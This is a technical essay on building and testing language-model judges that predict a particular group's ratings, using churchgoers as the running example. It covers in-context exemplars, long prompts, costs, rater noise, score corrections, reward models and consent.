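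Accuracy also levelled off early in two other experiments. In He and colleagues' tests of judges that compare chatbot replies, it stopped rising after four examples. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) predicted how effective people would find a message from their ratings of other messages, and accuracy was about the same with one past rating in the prompt as with seven. The paper suggests that a few ratings may be enough to set up such a system. But accuracy would also stay flat if the ratings hardly mattered and the model mostly predicted the most common answer. The paper notes that accuracy is less sensitive than other measures to how unevenly the answers are spread, so it is a poor measure for telling these explanations apart.

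### Why some groups gain more than others

Curves for groups are rarer, and an average curve can hide large differences between groups. In *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, Simmons and Savinov (2024) used the American National Election Studies, in which people rate their feelings toward eleven groups, including the two main parties, Christians, Muslims and Black Americans, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They asked GPT-3.5 to predict the average ratings by people of a given age, race, gender, income, education and party. They measured error as the average distance between the predictions and the real figures.

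In one experiment, the prompt contained zero, two, four or six complete sets of ratings from people with *other* combinations of traits. Adding sets reduced the average error, but mostly for non-Hispanic white people. The error for other racial groups stayed almost constant.

Simmons and Savinov suspect that this happened because they chose the exemplars at random from data that was about three-quarters white. If an eighth of the respondents are Black, six random exemplars include about 4.5 white respondents and 0.75 Black respondents on average, and 45% of such prompts include no Black respondents (0.875⁶). If an exemplar is useful only when it shares the target's race, a Black target would need 36 random exemplars to get as many useful ones as a white target gets from six. Choosing equal numbers from each race would take far fewer exemplars, but the researchers didn't test it.

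Their other experiment suggests that sampling isn't the whole explanation. The prompt gave the target group's average ratings of up to ten of the eleven groups, and the model predicted the rest. When the target group was white people, the error kept falling as the prompt included more of these ratings. When it was Black people, the error was roughly constant up to about six ratings and then rose, although every rating in this part of the prompt came from the target group.

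The model may have drawn conclusions from the ratings that hold mainly for the majority. For example, warmth toward Christians might predict warmth toward the Republican Party among white Americans but not among Black Americans. Noise in the human averages may also have contributed. The researchers divided 4,397 respondents into hundreds of combinations of traits, so many averages must come from only a few people, probably most often in the smaller racial groups. GPT-3.5 is also very old by now, but unbalanced samples are a problem for any model. If three-quarters of the churchgoers in a developer's data are Catholic, adding more randomly chosen judgments to the prompt will mainly add Catholic ones.

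### How far the curves go

Recent work on survey answers still uses fairly few exemplars. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which tests Claude Fable 5.2 among other models, compares prompts containing 29 real poll results with prompts containing none. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the model 15 or 20 real people's answers to the question it has to predict. We know of no published curve that follows a real group's opinions or value judgments past about 40 exemplars. Bigelow and colleagues fitted curves up to 128 exemplars, but for invented characters.

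The closest available evidence is about individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used a large German household survey to build "digital twins", which are models prompted to answer as one real person. For each of 500 people, the study tested prompts with 38 demographic facts and 0, 182, 364, 546 or all 728 of that person's other survey answers. The model then predicted 183 answers that were not in the prompt.

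The table shows averages for three models (Qwen 3 30B, Gemma 4 26B and Ministral 3 14B) when the prompt contained the original questions and answers and the models didn't reason first. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. The correlation measures how well the model predicts which people gave higher answers.

| Past answers in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | 0.29 |
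| 182 | 0.703 | 0.27 |
| 364 | 0.732 | 0.38 |
| 546 | 0.754 | 0.47 |
| 728 | 0.763 | 0.49 |

The first 182 answers added nothing, which is surprising because a handful helped a lot in other experiments. Most of the improvement came between 182 and 546 answers, and the last 182 added only a little. Kinzinger and Hartmann put the most divisive questions first, but a random order gave statistically the same curve, so the flat start is hard to explain. A developer who stopped at 182 answers could wrongly conclude that past answers are useless.

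The original answers also worked better than a written summary of them. With all 728 answers included and no reasoning, Gemma 4 reached 0.773 with the originals and 0.725 with the summary, while Qwen 3 barely differed (0.762 and 0.759). Summaries may therefore lose more information when they cover more answers.

This curve provides little evidence about values, however, because only seven of the questions the models had to predict, about 4%, concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics like work, housing, migration and income, where one answer can practically imply another. For example, someone who reports paying rent probably won't report owning the home they live in.

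*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found almost no benefit from a similar amount of data. It used an American dataset with more than 500 answers per person and predicted how the same people responded in 19 other studies. Accuracy was 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, and 0.748 with all the data. The difference between this result and Kinzinger and Hartmann's fits the lookup explanation. They chose their test questions at random from the same survey as the exemplars, so many probably had a closely related question in the prompt. A question from a separate study is less likely to have one. Several hundred ratings of replies about family life may therefore do little to help a judge rate a reply about euthanasia.

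Long answer histories also don't remove the exaggeration that comes with group labels. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), digital twins given up to 500 of a person's answers were still easier to predict from a few profile variables than the real people were. If simulated churchgoers are too typical of their age or party, averaging them will understate disagreement within each of these subgroups and overstate it between them.

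Pooled answers can improve more than individual ones. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated 500 members of a Dutch survey panel with three recent models. They compared prompts with 34 background facts, prompts that added a summary of the person's earlier answers, and prompts that also added the earlier answers most relevant to the new questions. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires. Distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and real answers to each question, where 0 means identical.

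| Prompt | Individual answers predicted correctly | Distance from real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Facts and summary | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Facts, summary and relevant answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Adding the relevant answers raised individual accuracy by only one point but reduced the distance between the predicted and real distributions by about a tenth. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. A model can get individuals' answers wrong and still get the group's percentages right if its errors cancel out. The predicted distributions were also closest to the real ones on subjects that included politics, values and religion, which is encouraging for a judge of churchgoers' opinions. However, these figures are for the panel as a whole, and the researchers didn't systematically vary the number of answers.

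### What happens to an exemplar in a long prompt

A model may accept a million tokens without making good use of them all. *AdapShot* (2026) describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025) that compared two kinds of task. When a few examples similar to the new item were enough to answer, models handled 64,000 tokens. When the answer depended on all the examples, some models were already getting worse at 16,000. If a churchgoer's rating takes 120 tokens, 16,000 tokens hold only about 130 examples.

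A judge for churchgoers has to find ratings of similar replies and estimate how strict churchgoers are in general. As the prompt gets longer, its estimate of their strictness may get worse while it can still find similar replies. The developer can state the overall rating percentages at the start of the prompt so that the judge doesn't have to work them out by counting.

Irrelevant exemplars can also draw attention away from the relevant ones. In a simplified attention head, each exemplar receives a score, and its share of the attention is proportional to e raised to that score. If k of the n exemplars are relevant and score g points higher than the rest, their combined share is

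k·e^g / (k·e^g + n − k).

With g = 5, a single relevant example gets 60% of the attention in a prompt with 100 examples, 13% in one with 1,000, and 1.5% in one with 10,000. But if 1% of the examples are relevant at every prompt length, their combined share stays at 60%. Real models combine many attention heads, so these figures only illustrate the principle. If a developer adds a thousand ratings of recipes to a few ratings of marriage advice, the recipe ratings can draw attention away from the marriage ratings when the judge needs them. Adding more ratings on the same mix of subjects should do less harm.

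The exact order of the examples matters less in longer prompts. When Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the examples, less than half as many predictions changed with 1,000 examples as with 10. Grouping the examples by label, however, had very little effect on small prompts but lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples. A developer who exports ratings from a spreadsheet sorted by verdict could easily make this mistake. Dong and colleagues further reduced the effect of order by adding up the probabilities from five shuffles.

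In Kinzinger and Hartmann's experiment with models from 2026, increasing the number of original answers in the prompt from 546 to 728 raised accuracy for all three models, with or without reasoning. But the correlation fell in three of those six comparisons, including by 0.04 for Gemma 4 with reasoning. So the longest prompt was still worth using for accuracy, though not always for telling people apart. The three models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the results may not hold for the leading commercial models or for prompts that approach a million tokens.

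### How many judgments fit

The number of examples that fit into a prompt depends mostly on how long the texts are. The past ratings in Sorensen and Choi's prompts were roughly 85 to 190 tokens each. At that size, a million-token window holds about 5,300 to 11,700 ratings.

Comparisons of chatbot replies take up much more space. If a user's request takes 100 tokens and each of the two replies takes 500, one example takes about 1,100 tokens and the context window holds about 900 examples. The examples in Bertsch and colleagues' classification tasks averaged only 21 to 27 tokens, so a thousand of them take about 25,000 tokens, which is enough space for only about 23 of these comparisons. A result from a thousand short questions is therefore weak evidence about a judge that has to read a thousand pairs of replies.

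The time needed to collect judgments may limit the number of examples more than the context window does. At the pace of He and colleagues' annotators, 10,000 judgments would take around 160 hours. If each example shows how 20 churchgoers rated a reply, 1,000 examples would require 20,000 judgments, which would take about 320 hours.

### The cost of a verdict

A long prompt is expensive mainly because the model has to process it again for every verdict. Prompt caching avoids most of this repetition by storing the results of processing the start of a prompt and reusing them for later prompts that begin with exactly the same text.

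Suppose a developer uses 1,000 exemplars, and each exemplar or new item takes 120 tokens. The provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million stored tokens, both invented prices. The training method described earlier scores eight answers to each instruction, so 10,000 instructions require 80,000 verdicts. The table leaves out the cost of the judge's output and of initially storing the prompt.

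| Method | Full-price tokens per verdict, or equivalent | Cost of 80,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 120 | $29 |
| 1,000 exemplars, read every time | 120,120 | $28,829 |
| 1,000 exemplars, cached | 12,120 | $2,909 |
| 1,000 exemplars, 50 items per prompt | 2,520 | $605 |
| Cached, with 50 items per prompt | 360 | $86 |

Caching cuts the cost by about 90%, but the judge still costs a hundred times as much as one without exemplars. Putting several new items into one prompt saves even more. With M exemplars and N new items of the same length, the number of tokens per verdict falls by a factor of

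N(M + 1) / (M + N),

which is about 48 here. Dong and colleagues, who derived this formula, used 50 items per prompt. They warn that larger numbers lead to more mistakes, including interference between items, especially in small models. Interference would be a particular problem for training feedback, because an answer's reward could then depend on which other answers happened to share its prompt.

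Ordinary caching doesn't work with retrieval because the examples change from item to item. Zhang and colleagues point out that the computation needed to process n new examples grows in theory with n², since the model relates each token to all earlier ones. With a fixed, cached set, the computation grows only in proportion to n.

But retrieval can still be cheaper if it needs fewer examples. At the invented prices, using 32 retrieved examples costs $950 for the 80,000 verdicts, a third of the price of using the cached set of 1,000. The costs are equal at 100 retrieved examples. Retrieval's accuracy advantage shrinks as the prompts grow. On the banking questions, Bertsch and colleagues found that retrieval was 51.5 points more accurate than choosing examples at random when the prompt had one example, and 4.9 points more accurate when it had 1,500.

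As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues choose one good set of examples and use it for every item. They train a small model on all the available examples, record how each one would change it, and pick the set whose average effect is closest to that of the full collection. With 4 to 128 examples, this beat random choice by about 4% on two models with around 70 billion parameters and by about 2% on five commercial models. The tasks included sentiment, common-sense reasoning and code. A set chosen to match the full collection should reflect the majority's judgments best, so a developer who cares about a minority of the churchgoers would have to check that the set includes that minority's judgments.

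Representing the group one member at a time takes about as many tokens as pooling everyone's ratings. With 40 ratings from each of 50 churchgoers, judging a new reply takes 50 short prompts totaling 246,000 tokens, compared with 240,120 for a single prompt containing all 2,000 ratings. Caching reduces these figures to the equivalent of 30,000 and 24,120 tokens, and the remaining difference is due to processing the new reply 50 times instead of once. The short prompts also keep each set of examples to about 5,000 tokens, far below the 16,000 at which some models began to lose track of the examples.

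## Testing the judge and comparing other uses of the same judgments

Collecting several hundred exemplars takes many hours of churchgoers' time, so a developer should check that they improve the judge. The developer could instead use the same judgments in a formula that corrects the judge's scores, or to train a model.

### A test that exemplars could fail

Suppose 300 churchgoers rate replies. The developer picks 200 at random to supply exemplars and keeps the ratings of the other 100 for the test. If the same people appear on both sides, the judge can score well by learning how those people use the scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also keeps participants apart. The test replies must be new too. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) keeps all items from one document or conversation on the same side, since the answer to one item can reveal the answer to a related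 one.

The judge with exemplars then has to beat several cheaper alternatives on the same test replies.

| Alternative | What it means if exemplars do no better |
|---|---|
| The judge with no label or exemplars | The exemplars don't help. |
| The judge with only a group label | One line of prompt would do as well. |
| The same exemplar replies, with non-churchgoers' ratings | The judge learned how people use the scale, not what churchgoers think. |
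| The churchgoers' most common answer, every time | The judge may not know which replies they object to. |
| The churchgoers' average answer shares, every time | The same, for predicted distributions. |

Swapping the churchgoers' ratings for those of non-churchgoers is the most informative comparison, and He and colleagues ran a version of it with individuals. Non-churchgoers need to rate the exemplar replies too, and the label has to stay the same in both prompts. The test also needs enough replies on which the two groups disagree, because where they agree, both sets of ratings should lead to the same verdict.

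A judge that always gives the most common answer can be hard to beat. Lyu and colleagues found that about 85% of the experts' fluency ratings in SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, were 5 out of 5, so a judge that always answers 5 would be right about 85% of the time. The test should therefore also measure how often the judge ranks two replies in the same order as the group.

Results should be reported separately for each group. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds that a judge's agreement with people depends more on the language than on which judge is used. Similarly, a good average for churchgoers could hide a poor result for Catholics.

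### How consistent members are with themselves

People don't always repeat their own judgments, which limits how well any judge can predict them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had originally found one reply much better, and 59% when they had found it slightly better.

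A simple model turns this into a ceiling on accuracy. If a person picks their usual favorite with probability p each time, two choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.80, so even a judge that always picked each person's usual favorite would predict only 80% of their choices. The true limit is higher if some people switched to "about the same", and 75 comparisons are too few to estimate it precisely.

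When people rate inconsistently, their group's opinion looks more divided than it is. Suppose 90% of churchgoers usually object to a reply, but each yes-or-no rating has a 20% chance of being the opposite of the person's usual view. The measured share who object is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A developer who knows the 20% figure from repeated ratings can recover the 90% figure by calculating (0.74 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.90.

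Annotators' consistency depends on the task, so the developer has to measure it on the replies in question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and they gave the same rating again in 16 to 19 of 24 cases. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), few annotation teams check whether annotators repeat their ratings, although this can help separate real differences of opinion from random error.

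*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) has participants answer the same 20 scenarios twice and gives more weight to the more consistent participants when it pools their answers. That reduces the effect of careless answers, but I'd be wary of it here, since a churchgoer who is torn about a reply may also change her answer.

### How many people should rate each test reply

Suppose churchgoers as a whole are evenly split on whether a reply is objectionable, and the judge correctly predicts 50%. If four churchgoers rate the reply, all four agree with probability 2/16, which puts the measured share 0.5 away from the truth. They split three to one with probability 8/16, which puts it 0.25 away, and two to two with probability 6/16. The perfect judge's expected total variation distance is therefore

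(2/16) × 0.5 + (8/16) × 0.25 = 0.1875.

This is the noise floor, the error that remains because only a few people rated the reply. For an even number n of raters and an evenly split group, the floor is C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the raters. For larger n, it is close to 0.4/√n. The table also gives the floor for the earlier four-step example, where the churchgoers' true shares were 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15.

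| Raters per reply | Yes or no, evenly split | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Adding more replies to the test makes the average score more precise, but only adding more raters per reply can lower the floor.

The floor also lets us express a judge's error as a sample size. The invented judge with exemplars was 0.12 from the churchgoers' true distribution, about as close as a random sample of nearly 30 churchgoers would be. The judge with a label was 0.45 away, only as close as a sample of two or three. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a formal version of this comparison for simulated survey answers. Asking a few real people is a serious alternative to using a model when the aim is just to learn a group's opinion. *Synthetic social data* (2025)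 found that even small or demographically skewed human samples estimated answers to the World Values Survey better than the six models it tested. But a small sample of people can't rate the 80,000 answers in a training run.

With very few raters, total variation can favor the less accurate judge. Suppose 80% of churchgoers object to a reply and three of them rate it. A judge that correctly predicts 80% has an expected distance of 0.205 from the raters' split, while one that predicts 100% has an expected distance of 0.200. The second judge would score slightly better even though it ignores the 20% who don't object.

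A proper scoring rule avoids this, because the true distribution always gets the best expected score. Lyu and colleagues use the ranked probability score for ordered answers. For one person's rating y it is

Σ (Fₖ − 1[y ≤ k])², summed over all steps but the last,

where Fₖ is the judge's running total up to step k, and 1[y ≤ k] is 1 if the rating is at or below step k and 0 otherwise. In the example, the correct judge now scores 0.16 and the other one 0.20, and lower is better.

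Many published tests have too few raters to measure a distribution well. Ten of Lyu and colleagues' 14 benchmarks have three raters per item. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) drops such items, because one dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that estimates of polarization improve little beyond 20 annotators per item. Twenty is reasonable for comparing judges, but reporting how far a judge is from the group may take closer to 100. At a minute per judgment, 100 people rating 50 replies would spend about 83 hours in total.

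Survey researchers can estimate the floor, the best measurable result, by resampling their respondents. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) estimate it at 0.031 for OpinionQA, using a version of earth mover's distance. Guessing that respondents split equally among the answers scores 0.178, so a model that scores 0.138 has closed only 27% of the gap between guessing and the floor.

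### Correcting the judge's scores

Kambhatla and colleagues corrected survey predictions with a regression, and a similar mapping can correct a judge's ratings. van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, tested this on 29 tasks, such as rating summaries, translations and the seriousness of medical questions. They write each rating as a row with a 1 for the chosen label and 0 elsewhere. With the judge's rows in a matrix Z and the people's in Y, they fit

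W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each row of W is then approximately the share of people who gave each label when the judge gave a particular one. A new item receives the label with the largest share. If churchgoers mostly say "slightly" when the judge says "very", the mapping changes every "very" to "slightly".

The mapping used up to 100 rated items per task and raised agreement with people by an average of 142% across three models. Putting one example of each label in the prompt raised average agreement by 0.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.14% for Mixtral 8x7B, but lowered it by 1.4% for Llama 3 70B.

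These figures aren't comparable, because the 142% is a relative increase and the changes from exemplars are in percentage points. A recalculation from the task results shows that the mapping raised Claude's accuracy by 10.4 points on average, compared with 0.8 for exemplars. Two tasks account for about half of the mapping's gain, and without them the average is 5.6 points. On one of the two, the fluency of summaries, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.7%.

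The fluency result may not require any judgment. After the mapping, all three models, though very different, scored about 80%, and most of the experts' ratings were 5. A mapping that turned nearly everything into a 5 would produce this result. Van den Burg and colleagues don't compare their method with always giving the most common answer.

The comparison with exemplars is also uneven, because the prompts contained only one exemplar per label while the mapping could learn from 100 items. It is good evidence that a handful of exemplars may not correct a judge's use of the scale, but it provides little evidence about prompts with hundreds. The mapping also can't distinguish between two replies that the judge rated the same, so it is much less useful for training feedback than for estimating how many replies a group would object to.

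Lyu and colleagues compared three more powerful corrections on judges without exemplars. The first transforms the judge's probabilities for each answer. The second is their own method, a form of steering. It uses a small trained component to correct the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an item, based on those activations and without changing the model's weights. The third is fine-tuning.

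The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B, and lower is better in every column. The first numeric column gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance from people's ratings, which ranges from 0 to 0.83 here. The other columns use proper scores, with only 100 training items.

| Method | 14 benchmarks, all training data | Answer quality, 100 items | Summary coherence, 100 items | Sentiment, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
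| Uncorrected judge | 0.565 | 0.960 | 1.095 | 0.728 |
| Transformed probabilities | 0.377 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.501 |
| Steering | 0.352 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.505 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.510 |

Any correction was far better than none, and with 100 items the simplest one was about as good as the others. With more data, fine-tuning did best. On sentiment with 1,000 items, it scored 0.451 (lower is better), against 0.482 for steering and 0.491 for transformed probabilities. The 100 items don't include the separate rated items that Lyu and colleagues used to choose settings, so the methods need more than 100 rated items in total. The corrections also transferred poorly. Transforming the probabilities scored 0.732 on average when trained on one benchmark and tested on another, compared with 0.489 when trained and tested on the same one.

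The raters in these benchmarks don't represent any particular group. The results show that a few hundred ratings can teach a judge how people's answers are distributed, but not that they can teach it what churchgoers value.

### Steering with 50 samples

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, used simpler steering. They ran a model on 50 items, once with a comment from a given perspective in the prompt and once without. They represented both runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. They then took the average difference between the two representations as a fixed vector and added it to the activations for every new item.

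On GlobalOpinionQA, steering reduced Llama 3.1 8B's Jensen–Shannon distance from people's answers from 0.345 to 0.291, while three random examples in the prompt left it at 0.347. Gemma 2 9B's distance fell from 0.414 to 0.289 with steering and to 0.290 with examples. But the examples also cut Gemma's score for identifying the most common answer from 27.9 to 1.2 out of 100, a drop that the distance alone doesn't show.

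Prompting with examples worked better than steering for both models on detecting hate speech. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models picked up on wording in the examples rather than the perspectives behind them. As with the fitted mapping, steering used more data than prompting, with 50 samples instead of three. Language models wrote the GlobalOpinionQA comments, so the GlobalOpinionQA result doesn't show that comments from 50 real churchgoers would work.

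### Learning from other groups first

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2024) needs only 15 to 20 answered questions from a new group because it learns from other groups beforehand. It adds a small separate model that reads a numerical summary of each question and answer, along with the share of the group that chose that answer. During training, the method hides some of a group's answers, and the small model predicts them from the rest. After training on many groups, the model can do the same for a group it hasn't seen.

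Zhao and colleagues tested their method on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, training on 40% to 80% of the groups and testing on the others. It beat the next-best method by 7.1% on the American groups and 8.4% on the countries. On average, the second-best method was a language model fine-tuned to predict a group's answers from examples in its prompt, which is consistent with the gains from Spectrum Tuning. Ordinary few-shot prompting did worse than giving the models no information about the group. They suspect the prompt format caused this, but the models, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B, are also very old now.

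For the churchgoers' judge, the developer would need the 15 to 20 answers and also ratings of similar replies from many other groups. Those ratings would be harder to get, because surveys collect many groups' opinions but not their ratings of chatbot replies.

Suh and colleagues trained the language model itself on a much larger collection, about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers to a question. On OpinionQA, their models' distance from people's answers was 0.094 to 0.106, compared with 0.166 to 0.186 for prompts with a label and five examples. The improvement extended to groups and surveys outside the training data. For Llama 3 70B, a label with examples did worse than the best label alone (0.166 against 0.138). But the model wrote out percentages when given examples, while the other figures came from token probabilities, so the format may explain some of that gap.

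### Training a reward model

A developer can also use the judgments to train a reward model, which scores replies directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained one on only 291 comparisons in which people strongly preferred one of two replies. A language model proposed about a dozen features that might explain the choices, such as whether a reply made unwarranted personal assumptions, and a simple regression estimated how much each one mattered. The reward model predicted 72.8% of the choices of people outside the training data, compared with 59.6% for a judge without examples. By the calculation used earlier, the ceiling for strong preferences is about 85%.

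That model learned what people in general wanted from replies that used their personal information. Training a separate model for each person is less reliable. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) trained reward models on individual users' writing and used them to pick the best of up to 30 drafts. For a quarter of users writing product reviews, the models gave all drafts nearly the same score, which made the scores useless for choosing. For 37% of requests for scholarly titles, the models tended to score worse drafts higher. The researchers fixed much of this by having the model also estimate its uncertainty, so that inconsistent data had less influence on training. They measured quality by overlap with what the user had written, which is very different from moral approval.

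### When verdicts become rewards

Suppose a judge correctly estimates that 55% of churchgoers prefer reply A to reply B. If the developer marks A as chosen and B as rejected, the model receives the same feedback as if every churchgoer had preferred A.

The usual model of preferences is P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the rewards for the two replies. The table shows the reward difference that fits each kind of feedback.

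| Feedback from the judge | How often A wins in training | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 100% | Grows without limit |
| One randomly drawn member's verdict each time | 55% on average | 0.20 |
| The estimated share | 55% | 0.20 |
| The share, sharpened | 73% | 1.00 |

Drawing verdicts at random adds noise, so using the share directly is usually better if the training method allows it. Suh and colleagues likewise trained on full answer distributions rather than the most common answer. The last row follows *Preference learning made easy* (2025), which averages a judge's probability over both orders of the replies, then divides the log-odds of that average by 0.2 to simulate more opinionated preferences.

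Keeping the 45% in the reward doesn't guarantee that the trained model's replies will reflect them. In the formula for reward training given earlier, a reward difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.20β). If the two replies start out equally likely, the trained model produces A 55% of the time when β = 1 but 98% of the time when β = 20.

The training method that scores eight answers and divides by the standard deviation also removes the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous group. For example, if two answers have rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so they become +1 and −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 also become +1 and −1. A developer who wants to preserve the difference has to skip the division.

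Filtering can remove cases on which people are divided, too. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) trains a small model on a judge's verdicts and keeps only the 307 of 382 pairs of replies on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. This is a sensible way to guard against a judge that favors whichever reply comes first. But a judge of churchgoers' views would probably change its verdict with the order most often when churchgoers are closely divided, so the filter would tend to keep the pairs on which they agree.

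With ratings instead of comparisons, the developer has to decide how much strong objections count. Here are invented shares for two replies.

| | Not at all | Slightly | Fairly | Very | Average (0–3) | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.55 | 3.15 |
| Reply B | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 3.50 |

A reward based on the average rating is higher for B, although twice as many churchgoers find B very objectionable. Squaring the ratings before averaging them gives strong objections more weight and makes the reward higher for A. Penalizing only the share who answer "very" also makes it higher for A. No test of the judge's accuracy can settle which of these rewards is right. But a reward that depends on the "very" share requires an accurate estimate of it, and with 20 raters the estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points when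 the true share is 15%.

Another option is to train several models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues propose a set of reward functions in which the proportion that scores A above B matches the proportion of people who prefer A. If 55% of people prefer A, 11 of 20 reward functions would score A higher and nine would score B higher.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on feedback from a judge shown one group's judgments. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* gives a judge two or three human-rated examples, but uses it to score text rather than to train a model. Zhao and colleagues point out that their small model could serve as a reward function, but they tested it only on survey answers.

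*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of an ordinary judge that hadn't been checked against the preferences of Indian-language speakers. On tasks that called for English output, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the original Indian-language text instead. The released model doesn't include this training. A judge that passes every test on ordinary replies can still fail on the replies a model learns to write for it, so churchgoers should also rate some of the trained model's replies.

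### Consent and membership

A person's past ratings can reveal a lot about them, especially ratings about religion. Removing names may not be enough to protect their identity, since the classifier described earlier could nearly always recognize an annotator from 50 labels with explanations. Answer shares for the whole group reveal much less than one member's ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had participants extract and edit their own profiles, told them to leave out sensitive information, and didn't upload their full chat histories.

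People who agree to rate replies also may not have agreed to represent churchgoers, or to let their ratings train a chatbot that tries to persuade churchgoers. Zhao and colleagues warn that their method could be misused to influence members of a group and that it would reproduce harmful preferences as readily as good ones.

The developer also has to decide who counts as a churchgoer before looking at the ratings. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often each pair of annotators agrees on the same texts and clusters those who agree most, using no personal information beyond anonymous identifiers. In one dataset, this sorted eleven Nigerian Pidgin speakers into three clusters. Across 40 datasets, modeling the clusters worked better than modeling each annotator separately or using only the majority's labels.

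Clusters like these could reveal distinct camps among churchgoers, but they are a poor way to define who belongs to the group. A churchgoer who disagrees with most of the others would end up in a different cluster, so the judge would represent churchgoers as more united than they are.
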